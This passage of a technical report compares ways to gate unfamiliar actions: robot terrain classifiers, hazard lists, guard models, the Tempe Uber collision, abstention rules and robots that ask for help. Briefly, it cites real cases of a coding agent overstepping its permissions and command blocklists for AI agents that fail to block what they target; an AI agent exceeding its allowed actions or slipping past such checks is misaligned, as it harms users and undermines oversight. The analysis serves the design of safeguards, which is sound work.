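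Networks trained in the Arroyo did much worse in the Mojave. They rated only 58% to 60% of the ground as low-risk and 48% to 57% of the vegetation as high-risk, which is close to chance. They blocked a lot of good ground, as a default-to-unsafe rule should in an unfamiliar place, but they also let through about half the vegetation, so the reconstruction error was no longer a useful measure of risk. Some of that vegetation was harmless, since the Mojave has more small plants that the vehicle can drive over, but the labels didn't separate those plants from the rest.

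The networks made the opposite mistake with shadows, rating about 60% of shadowed ground as high-risk, although a shadow doesn't change what the ground can carry. Seo and colleagues point to a deeper weakness in the method: autoencoders can often redraw things they have never seen. When they ran it on RELLIS-3D, it labelled 63% of the unsafe pixels as safe.

### Treating undriven ground as a mixture

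Positive-unlabelled learning treats undriven ground as a mix of safe and unsafe patches. If the designer knows the proportions, they can use subtraction to work out how many unsafe patches a classifier accepts, without knowing which ones they are.

Let π be the share of undriven ground that is safe. Let *D* be the share of driven patches that the classifier permits, and *U* the share of undriven patches that it permits. Its total error, called the risk, is

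risk = π × (1 − *D*) + (*U* − π × *D*).

The first part counts false blocks, and the part in brackets counts missed harms. If the classifier treats safe ground the same way whether or not the robot has driven there, the safe patches it permits should make up a share π × *D* of all undriven patches. Any other undriven patches it permits must be unsafe. Training replaces these counts with a smooth penalty but keeps the subtraction.

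Suppose 600 of 1,000 undriven patches are safe, so π is 0.6. The classifier permits 90% of driven patches and 580 of the undriven ones. If it also permits 90% of the safe undriven patches, then 540 of those 580 are safe and 40 are unsafe. It wrongly blocks the other 60 safe patches, so the risk is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The miss rate is 40 out of 400 unsafe patches, or 10%.

However, nobody knows π in a new place, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the designer guesses 0.5, the same observations imply 130 missed harms among 500 unsafe patches, a miss rate of 26%. If the designer guesses 0.7, they imply minus 50 missed harms, which is impossible. A widely used version of the method, which Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017, replaces a negative value with zero, so the estimate would be no missed harms when there are really 40.

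The track is also not a fair sample of everything the robot could cross, because people prefer to drive on easy ground. Suppose the classifier permits 90% of driven patches but only 60% of the safe undriven ones, because many of those are rougher. It now permits 360 safe patches and the same 40 unsafe ones. With the correct π of 0.6, the bracket is 0.40 − 0.54, which is negative again, so the formula gives no missed harms when there are 40. It also gives 60 false blocks when there are 240.

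Even so, using undriven ground imperfectly is much better than ignoring it. In the *ScaTE* tests, Seo and colleagues ran the 2017 version with π set to 0.5. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe points, was 85% on a mountain trail and 70% on RELLIS-3D, where the one-class methods had scored 50%. Their own method, which sorts undriven points into groups much as LORT does and needs no value for π, reached 94% and 79%. The mountain-trail test was easy, though, because the researchers labelled only points that were obviously safe or obviously unsafe.

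They also found that, with this classifier, the simulated compact car drove around bushes it had never touched. Without the classifier, the network predicted an easy ride through the bushes, easier than over a passable bump beside them, and steered the car into them.

### Sorting the undriven ground, or inventing hazards

*GSAT* (Cho, Park and colleagues, March 2026) does not need π, because its network sorts undriven ground as it learns. The system divides laser scans into a grid of cells 15 cm across and maps each cell to a point in an abstract space. The driven cells define a sphere centred on their average position, with a radius based on their average distance from that centre. Training pulls driven cells, and any undriven cells already inside the sphere, towards the centre, and pushes the undriven cells outside the sphere further away.

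The researchers compared this with simpler treatments on two datasets, RELLIS-3D and DITER++. For DITER++, they trained on night data from a park and tested on daytime data from the same park. The table gives the false-block rate and the share of permitted ground that was dangerous.

| Undriven ground in training | RELLIS-3D: false blocks | RELLIS-3D: dangerous share of permitted ground | DITER++: false blocks | DITER++: dangerous share of permitted ground |
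|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.1% | 45% | 2% | 23% |
| All pushed away | 47% | 3% | 42% | 13% |
| Pushed away if outside the sphere, otherwise ignored | 41% | 2% | 24% | 12% |
| Pushed away if outside, pulled in if inside | 35% | 3% | 19% | 3% |

GSAT, in the last row, has the best balance on both datasets. It still blocks a third of the harmless ground on RELLIS-3D, though this may be partly because the labels count uneven grass as safe. The figures probably overstate performance slightly, because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the evaluation data. The sorting also carries a risk, because if a dangerous cell starts inside the sphere, training pulls it further in.

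The recorded drives went in similar directions, so much of what the network treated as unfamiliar was ordinary ground seen from a new angle. Cho and colleagues added rotated, mirrored or tilted copies of the scans, a simple step that mattered more than the sorting. The copies cut the false-block rate on RELLIS-3D from 72% to 35%, while the dangerous share of permitted ground rose only from 2% to 3%.

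They also mapped one route with both a legged robot and a wheeled one. The legged robot had trained by walking through low bushes, and its map showed them as passable. The map from the wheeled robot, which had trained only on uneven road, showed the bushes as dangerous. Cho and colleagues judged these maps by eye and had decided beforehand which robot could cope with bushes. The wheeled robot's map therefore records where people drove it, which may not match where it could drive.

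*SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing unsafe examples artificially, using an image generator to add hazards to a fifth of the training pictures. In off-road scenes, these include logs, rocks and tree stumps. Adding this method to LORT cut the miss rate on real RELLIS-3D images from 10.0% to 8.7% and the false-block rate from 11.0% to 3.0%. (These starting rates differ from LORT's published ones.) The false-block rate may have fallen more because a network trained on definite examples of danger is less likely to treat other things as unsafe.

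A batch of painted objects in which four out of five were cropped or distorted worked at least as well as a carefully chosen batch. But someone still has to choose what to paint, so the method adds a short list of known hazards to a default-to-unsafe rule. Kim and colleagues also report that the miss rate on test pictures with painted hazards fell from 11.7% to 10.3%. Those hazards came from the same generator as the training ones, so the test can't show how the network would treat a danger that nobody thought of.

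### A few minutes of human driving

Wild Visual Navigation, which Frey and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Oxford, learns while a person is still driving the robot, a four-legged ANYmal about the size of a large dog. It can learn quickly because it starts from DINO-ViT, a vision network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures, which produces similar descriptions for things that look alike. A small second network then only has to learn which descriptions belong to ground the robot has crossed. The system splits each picture into about 100 segments, and each segment serves as an example.

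For segments the robot has crossed, training pushes the predicted score towards the measured one, which depends on how well the robot kept its speed. For all others it pushes the score towards zero, but with a force that depends on how strange the segment looks. The system gets this from a redrawing error like the one above, which it converts into a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The penalty for giving an uncrossed segment the score *s* is

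(1 − *c*) × *s*².

Suppose the network scores both a patch of grass beside the track and a tree at 0.9. The grass closely resembles ground the robot has crossed, so its *c* is 0.95 and its penalty is about 0.04. The tree's *c* is 0.05 and its penalty is about 0.77. Training soon lowers the tree's score and barely changes the grass's. The network thus learns to treat unfamiliar things as unsafe by default, but less strongly the more they resemble safe ground.

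In a park in Oxford, the system's predictions were still poor after 21 seconds of training. After two minutes it marked bare earth as passable and a tree as impassable, and over three loops of the park the area it marked as passable spread from one patch of grass to others. In a woodland, a person drove the robot through loose earth and grass for two minutes, then gave it eight goals deliberately placed behind trees. The robot reached all eight. The trial used one robot and no competing method, so it shows that two minutes of training can be enough, but not how often.

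Mattamala and Frey (2025) describe an extended version with front and rear cameras, which they tested on a seven-minute walk at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen that began in a laboratory and ended on grass. In a corridor, the system marked closed glass doors and windows as impassable, while a map based on shape alone showed them as open space. The system had no specific information about glass, but it had learned from floors, which glass doors don't resemble.

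### Tall grass

Tall grass is a good test for telling the three kinds of classifier apart, because it has the shape of an obstacle but a legged robot can walk through it.

In Wytham Woods, near Oxford, the researchers drove ANYmal through tall grass, loose branches and bushes, then compared three maps of the same patch. One came from a rule about height and slope, and another from a trained model that also used only the shape of the ground. Both correctly marked the trees as obstacles, but they also marked the grass as an obstacle because it appears in a height map as a row of spikes. The third, from Wild Visual Navigation, marked the trees as obstacles and the grass as passable, because the human driver had already taken the robot through the grass. The comparison covers one patch of forest and gives no error rates.

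A robot that has never walked on grass makes the same mistake as the shape-based maps, but from lack of experience. In another test in the Oxford park, a person drove ANYmal along a gravel footpath for less than two minutes, and the researchers then switched off learning. The robot followed the path on runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km and mostly kept to the middle, away from the grass. In the earlier test, the same model of robot had walked over grass in the same park, and only the training drive was different.

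Here the researchers wanted the robot to stay on the path. For a robot delivering something across the lawn, the same behaviour would mean a long detour or a failed trip. In a simulation by Cho and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to cross hilly ground with low bushes that it could drive through. GSAT reached the goal in all ten trials, with an average of 0.2 collisions. A rule with hand-set limits on steps, roughness and slope reached it in four, with an average of 6.6 collisions, and an earlier self-supervised method called LeSTA reached it in six, with an average of 4.6. Cho and colleagues attributed many of these failures to the planner treating passable bushes as obstacles. LeSTA and GSAT had trained on the same drives, which included low bushes, so driving over something during training doesn't guarantee that every method will learn to permit it.

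Avoiding the meadow also keeps the robot from correcting its mistake, because it gets labels only from ground it crosses. People are unlikely to report the error either, since the robot just drives around the meadow. SafeOpt expands its safe set through its own tests, but these systems rely on a person to take the controls and drive through the grass. Two minutes of driving can add every similar meadow to the permitted ground.

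A designer can also enlarge the permitted area by lowering the standard, but that is riskier. On one of the footpath runs, the researchers raised the share of doubtful segments that the system could accept from 15% to 30%. The robot then wandered onto very muddy grass that looked similar to the path, and a person had to steer it back. The looser threshold had permitted the mud without any driving data to show whether the robot could cross it.

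All these methods treat resemblance to safe ground as evidence of safety. They can therefore stop a robot at a strange-looking hazard, such as a glass door, but miss one that looks familiar, such as mud or a ditch hidden in tall grass. *Contrastive Label Disambiguation for Self-Supervised Terrain Traversability Learning in Off-Road Environments* reports that positive-unlabelled and anomaly-detection methods have limited ability to tell good ground from bad where the surroundings look much the same.

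### Why terrain suits the method

Terrain repeats itself, so a robot that drives a narrow track through a field gathers evidence about thousands of patches of nearly the same grass. This evidence often weakens only slowly with distance. When Frey and colleagues tested their system away from where it was trained, the network trained on a hillside was 82% accurate in a forest, about as accurate as the network trained in that forest. The network trained on grassland was only 73% accurate there. All three sites were within a few kilometres of each other and recorded on the same day, and the researchers expect larger drops between seasons or between town and country.

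A robot can also measure how a crossing went. If its feet slip or its wheels spin, it moves slower than commanded within seconds, and it can usually back out and record a low score. This measure is crude, and Mattamala and Frey name it as one of the main things to improve. It misses slow damage, such as a thorn in a tyre, and it can't help with a cliff, because the robot gets its first bad measurement only when it is already falling.

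The demonstrator also supplies the safe starting point that SafeOpt needs. A person who knows the robot chooses the first safe ground, keeps away from the cliff and drives the robot again if it proves too cautious. A coding agent's user can also demonstrate safe commands, but a command's appearance is a much less reliable guide to its effects than the look of grass is to whether the robot can cross it. A harmful command may also run without a warning sign like the slipping that alerts a robot to bad ground.

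## The case for naming hazards and permitting everything else

The case for a hazard-flagging rule starts from the claim that most unfamiliar actions are harmless. A coding agent that joins a new project soon encounters unfamiliar scripts, folders and test commands, and nearly all of them do what a programmer would expect. A delivery robot in a new town finds new paving on every street. A rule that blocks whatever is new will therefore mostly block useful work.

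Dangerous actions are hard to find even for people who look for them. To test the classifier in its coding agent, Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work but only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. These numbers suggest that dangerous actions are rare, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because Anthropic picked out the 52 cases separately. They also don't separate new actions from familiar ones.

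Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 unfamiliar actions, of which five are dangerous. A default-to-unsafe rule with no evidence about any of them blocks them all. A hazard-flagging rule that catches four of the five, and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless actions, permits about 985 harmless actions and one dangerous one. If each harmless action adds one unit of value, the hazard-flagging rule does better as long as the dangerous action it misses does less than about 985 units of harm.

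More generally, let *q* be the share of unfamiliar actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. If blocking does no harm of its own, and a dangerous action brings no benefit, the hazard-flagging rule wins when

*C* / *V* < (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) / (*q* × *m*).

At the earlier ratio of 1,000, the two rules would perform almost equally well. The result depends heavily on *m*. If the list caught only one of the five dangerous actions, the limit would fall from 985 to about 246. *m* has to be the miss rate for unfamiliar actions, because a list can do well in tests on known hazards and much worse on new ones.

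Supporters of hazard lists reply that new actions usually cause familiar kinds of damage. There are many ways to delete a database, but they all result in lost data. Anthropic's coding agent has more than twenty default block rules, which fall into only four groups. The main hazards for a wheeled robot are hitting something, falling, tipping over and getting stuck.

Naming a hazard also makes a block easier to dispute. If a classifier blocks a command because it would overwrite a team's shared history, the user can check whether that is true, ask for an exception or get the rule changed. Users can hardly dispute a block based on unfamiliarity, because they have no mistake to point to.

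### Obstacle rules for robots

The simplest obstacle rules use a height map, a grid that records the ground's height in each cell. The designer works out from the robot's build the highest step and steepest slope it can handle. Suppose the limits are 15 cm and 25 degrees. If two neighbouring cells differ in height by 20 cm, the rule blocks that edge. If the ground rises smoothly by 30 cm over a metre, the slope is about 17 degrees and the rule permits it.

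A rule that blocks driving at a 20 cm step doesn't require the robot to identify the object, because a step that high stops its wheels whether the step is a kerb, a log or something the robot has never encountered. The rule also works on the first day in a new place, without any driving record, and an operator who doubts a block can measure the step.

These rules fail where shape is a poor guide to danger. They blocked the tall grass in Wytham Woods, where terrain ratings that a robot had learned from its own driving did better. They also permit the dried-up lake bed, because the thin crust over the mud is flat. If the robot's laser can't reach the bottom of a ditch, the map has no heights there and the rule has no step to measure, so the designer has to decide whether to block or permit cells with no data.

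### Guard models and written policies

A guard model is a language model that checks text for harm, usually a user's request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. Some come with a fixed list of harms. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. The ninth, attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, applies only to requests. The Qwen team trained the model on over 1.19 million examples. Some were paired, such as a request for how to make a bomb and one for how to make a cake, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

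Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. Its developers found that doubling the share of safe examples in training made the model more permissive. They used this effect to train stricter and more permissive versions, and called a text controversial if the versions labeled it differently. An operator can run the finished model in a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

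Neither strict mode nor loose mode is best everywhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which run up to 100 and fall with both missed harms and false alarms. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one set of requests, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another. People who agree on which harms to name can still disagree about where each one begins.

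Other guard models use a list of hazards that the operator writes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two downloadable models that read a written policy along with the text to be judged. The policy defines its terms, describes what does and doesn't break the rules, and gives borderline examples. The model can return the number of the broken rule and a short reason. In one example, the output cites rule H2.f because a text compares a protected group to animals. An operator who disagrees can rewrite the rule and use the new version without retraining the model.

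*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 18 guard models, found that only a few explain their verdicts. Explanations may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy.

A harm that no category covers usually passes as safe. In the simplest format in OpenAI's guide, the model outputs 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, so a harm that the policy's writer never considered gets a 0, just as a harmless recipe does. The software described in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* makes every reply end in either VIOLATION or SAFE, so an uncovered harm would be marked SAFE. OpenAI advises policy writers to send ambiguous cases to a person, but a text can be unambiguous and still fall outside every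 rule.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label doesn't solve this either, because the strict and permissive versions can agree that an unlisted harm is safe. The list does have a catch-all category for immoral content, "Unethical Acts", which will catch some harms that nobody listed. But a category that broad loses much of the advantage of naming hazards, because telling users their text was blocked as unethical explains little more than telling them it was blocked as unfamiliar.

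The gaps depend on what the designers had in mind. ShieldGemma, a Google guard model in the *TRACE* tests, has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. None plainly covers a leaked medical record, which Qwen3Guard lists under personal information. Both lists were written for conversations, and none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories plainly covers a coding agent that deletes its owner's database by mistake, since the deletion is not violent, illegal or immoral.

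With gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator could close that last gap with one new rule, but long lists can make the model less accurate. OpenAI's guide reports that accuracy drops slightly with each additional policy, and suggests a policy length of about 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words). In a test where the model had to apply several policies at once, the larger version labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. A score that low can still reflect high accuracy on each policy. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was 93% accurate on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Even so, OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

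### Why lists of hazards stay incomplete

For decades, security specialists have objected to lists of hazards. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who had written firewall software in the 1990s, called making such lists "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer, and he thought it absurd to track all those viruses when he could list the programs he used and block everything else.

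Ranum gives the example of a client who wanted a bank's website to reject requests that looked like known attacks. He persuaded the client to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he reports that the site held up well.

Ranum's advice suits a bank's website, which has a fixed set of pages. But a coding agent writes new commands all day, so a list of every good command would be far longer than a list of the main dangers. Ranum's count also compares individual viruses with individual programs, though the 75,000 viruses did far fewer than 75,000 kinds of damage. And if one of the 30 permitted programs can run any code it receives, permitting it allows nearly everything else.

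A permission list can itself depend on a list of hazards. When a user switches Anthropic's coding agent to automatic approval, the system cancels earlier permissions that would let the agent run any code. It identifies these from a list of permissions that are too broad, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". If the list misses one, the agent can run dangerous commands without the classifier checking them.

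The lists that people write for themselves also have gaps. Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 real command blocklists for AI agents in *One Goal, Many Commands* and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block what they were meant to block.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

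| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
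| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, on a collision course |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. An object in the "other" category had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay still and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

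The system also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its safety drivers practised with dummies that stepped into the road, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

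The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but didn't brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. The driver, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.

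Judging by the recorded speeds, the late recognition seems to have mattered more than the delay. The system also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, if it had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within that limit, the Volvo would still have been going more than 30 mph when it reached her. The system needed to recognize the danger while she was still crossing the next lane.

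The collision is strong evidence against making a system's response depend entirely on an object's category. The sensors had detected something in the road, but the system treated unclassified objects as stationary. A system that permits anything it can't classify can make the same mistake with an object it has clearly detected.

The Uber crash is weaker evidence against naming hazards at all. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which recognized pedestrians and cyclists by category but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed track, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting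 it.

The collision also doesn't show that braking for every unclassified object would be safer overall, since that would bring back the false alarms Uber was trying to avoid. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

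### Defining hazards by their effects

Uber made two changes to how the system predicted movement. It added jaywalking to the list of a pedestrian's possible goals. It also made the system keep an object's previous positions when the classification changed, so predictions depended less on that list. In Uber's simulation of the collision, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The new software also classified her correctly, so we can't tell from the simulation how much each change helped.

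The second change suggests the best reply to Ranum. A designer can define a hazard by what it would do instead of what it looks like. For a car, a hazard is anything whose recent movement will bring it into the car's path, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or something the car has no label for. The step limit for a robot already works this way, so it can handle objects the robot has never encountered. For a coding agent, a rule against deleting data that nobody can restore covers every command that does so, including ones that don't exist yet. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command by its real-world impact, not just its text.

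Rules like these can stay short while the number of dangerous objects and commands keeps growing, but the classifier has to predict an action's effect before it happens. A robot can measure a step before reaching it, and a car can follow an object's movement without knowing what the object is. The effects of commands are harder to predict. A classifier can read `./tools/prune.sh` before it runs, but if the script downloads its list of folders from another computer, the classifier can't tell what it will delete or whether it would break the rule against permanent deletion.

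## The case for abstaining and asking a reviewer

When a classifier can't tell what `./tools/prune.sh` will delete, a reviewer often can. The person who wrote the script knows which folders it clears, and a stronger model could fetch the list and read it first. Blocking by default and permitting by default both ignore this information, so each gets one of the two identical-looking `make clean` commands wrong. A reviewer who opens the build file can get both right. The case for abstaining is that this information is often worth more than the delay and effort of getting it.

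### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published a rule for when to abstain in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let an error cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and abstaining cost *d*. If the most likely answer has probability *P*, giving that answer costs 1 − *P* on average, so the machine should abstain when

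1 − *P* > *d*.

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when at least 80% sure. The rewards that Kang and colleagues used lead to the same threshold. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining is never the better choice if it is more than half as bad as an error.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off than Chow's single threshold.

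### Three answers with unequal costs

An action classifier needs separate thresholds because a missed harm is usually far worse than a false block. Suppose a missed harm has a loss of 100, a false block 1, asking 0.5 and a correct decision 0. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 100 × *p* for permitting and 1 − *p* for blocking. The loss for asking is 0.5 whatever *p* is, as long as the reviewer is always right.

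| Probability of harm | Permit | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Permit |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Block |

Permitting has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is below 0.005, blocking when it is above 0.5, and asking when it is in between. A classifier that is 99% sure an action is harmless should therefore still ask. The range where asking is best shrinks as the loss from asking rises. With a loss of 0.9, it runs only from 0.009 to 0.1. Permitting and blocking have the same expected loss, about 0.99, when the probability of harm is 1 in 101. If the loss from asking is above about 0.99, asking is never the best choice.

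Asking a reviewer about only some actions can greatly reduce the total loss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar actions are dangerous. Permitting them all gives a loss of 2,000, blocking them all gives 980, and asking about them all gives 500. Now suppose the classifier correctly assigns a 0.1% probability of harm to 800 of the actions, 5% to 190 and 97% to 10. It permits the 800, asks about the 190 and blocks the 10, for a total loss of about 175.

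### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are not always right. Suppose the reviewer approves 10% of the dangerous actions and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Asking then costs

0.5 + 10 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*).

Asking is now best when the probability of harm is between about 0.006 and 0.041, instead of between 0.005 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, the expected loss is about 1.5 for asking and 0.9 for blocking. When a missed harm is this serious, a reviewer who misses one in ten harmful actions is worth consulting only about actions that are already probably safe.

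Learning to defer trains a classifier to account for the reviewer's mistakes as well as its own. Each training example records the input, the correct verdict and the reviewer's verdict, so the classifier can learn where each of them tends to go wrong. It might learn that a reviewer reliably spots commands that delete files but often approves bad changes to network settings. It would then send a doubtful deletion to the reviewer and block an equally doubtful network change. A classifier that used only its own uncertainty would send both to the reviewer.

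Records of a reviewer's mistakes are hard to collect because dangerous actions are rare. If a reviewer approved five of the 52 real cases of overstepping that Anthropic gathered, the estimated miss rate would be about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 21%. No such record exists for unfamiliar actions, and approval fatigue can make an old record understate how often the reviewer now makes mistakes.

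### Limiting the error rate instead

People often can't quantify the burden of asking a reviewer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to set a maximum error rate and let the classifier decide as many cases as it can within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

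Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs that the classifier decides. A classifier that decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 1%. Abstaining on doubtful cases usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off.

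Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples that it hasn't seen. It ranks the examples by the classifier's confidence, then searches for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit. A low observed error rate could be luck, so the method calculates an upper bound for the true rate at each threshold it tries. If the classifier makes *k* errors on the *n* examples above the threshold, the bound *b* is the solution of

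Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *b*ʲ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples from *n*, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the classifier makes no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, which underlies the 3/*n* rule for actions with a clean record. Trying more thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

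Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 photographs to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it.

| Maximum error rate | Coverage in the check | Error rate in the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The network could therefore cut its error rate from 6.5% to under 1% by abstaining on about a fifth of the photographs. The formal guarantee looks weaker than claimed, though. For the 1% limit, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%, which should fail only once in 1,000 times. But the network made about 31 errors on the 3,900 photographs above the threshold, and with those figures their formula gives a bound of about 1.5%.

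An overall error rate can also hide an action classifier's most serious errors. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that permits everything has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 0.1%, even though it stops no dangerous actions. The limit has to apply to missed harms separately.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making language models abstain on factual questions: training the model itself to abstain, and leaving the model unchanged but withholding answers when a separate confidence score is too low. It measures coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). A training method called TruthRL led to fewer errors than withholding at the same coverage, but it was no better at choosing which questions to skip. The original model had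 got about 84% of the skipped questions wrong, and the best confidence score did equally well. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Its coverage also barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, while an operator can move a separate threshold at any time. If this carries over to actions, a separate threshold is the better design, because the right balance between avoiding errors and asking a reviewer differs from one user to the next.

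### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks

A classifier can also abstain when more than one answer remains plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which answers are still plausible. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

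A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model then gives each letter a confidence. These confidences may be badly wrong, so the researchers calibrate them on 400 example scenarios with known right options. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model gave that option little weight.

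Suppose the robot should succeed in at least 85% of scenarios. With 400 scores sorted from lowest to highest, the basic method takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.28. It might give the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, in which case it keeps both and asks which one the person means. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, it keeps only that option and goes ahead without asking.

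The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has at least an 85% chance of falling within the first 341, in which case the right option is among those the robot keeps. Assuming the person answers correctly, the robot fails only if the right option is missing. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff, so that a single set of 400 scenarios gives the target success rate with 99% probability. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the step at which the model was least confident in the right action, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

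"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most confident, until their combined confidence reaches a target. In one trial a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and in the other a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The simpler method was tuned to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

| Trial and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
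|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its planning targets of 75% for the toy food and 85% for the kitchen. The robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Asking for help clearly improved the results, but the robot still needed a person for two-thirds of the kitchen tasks and at least once in 92% of the toy-food tasks. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer ones would probably ask less.

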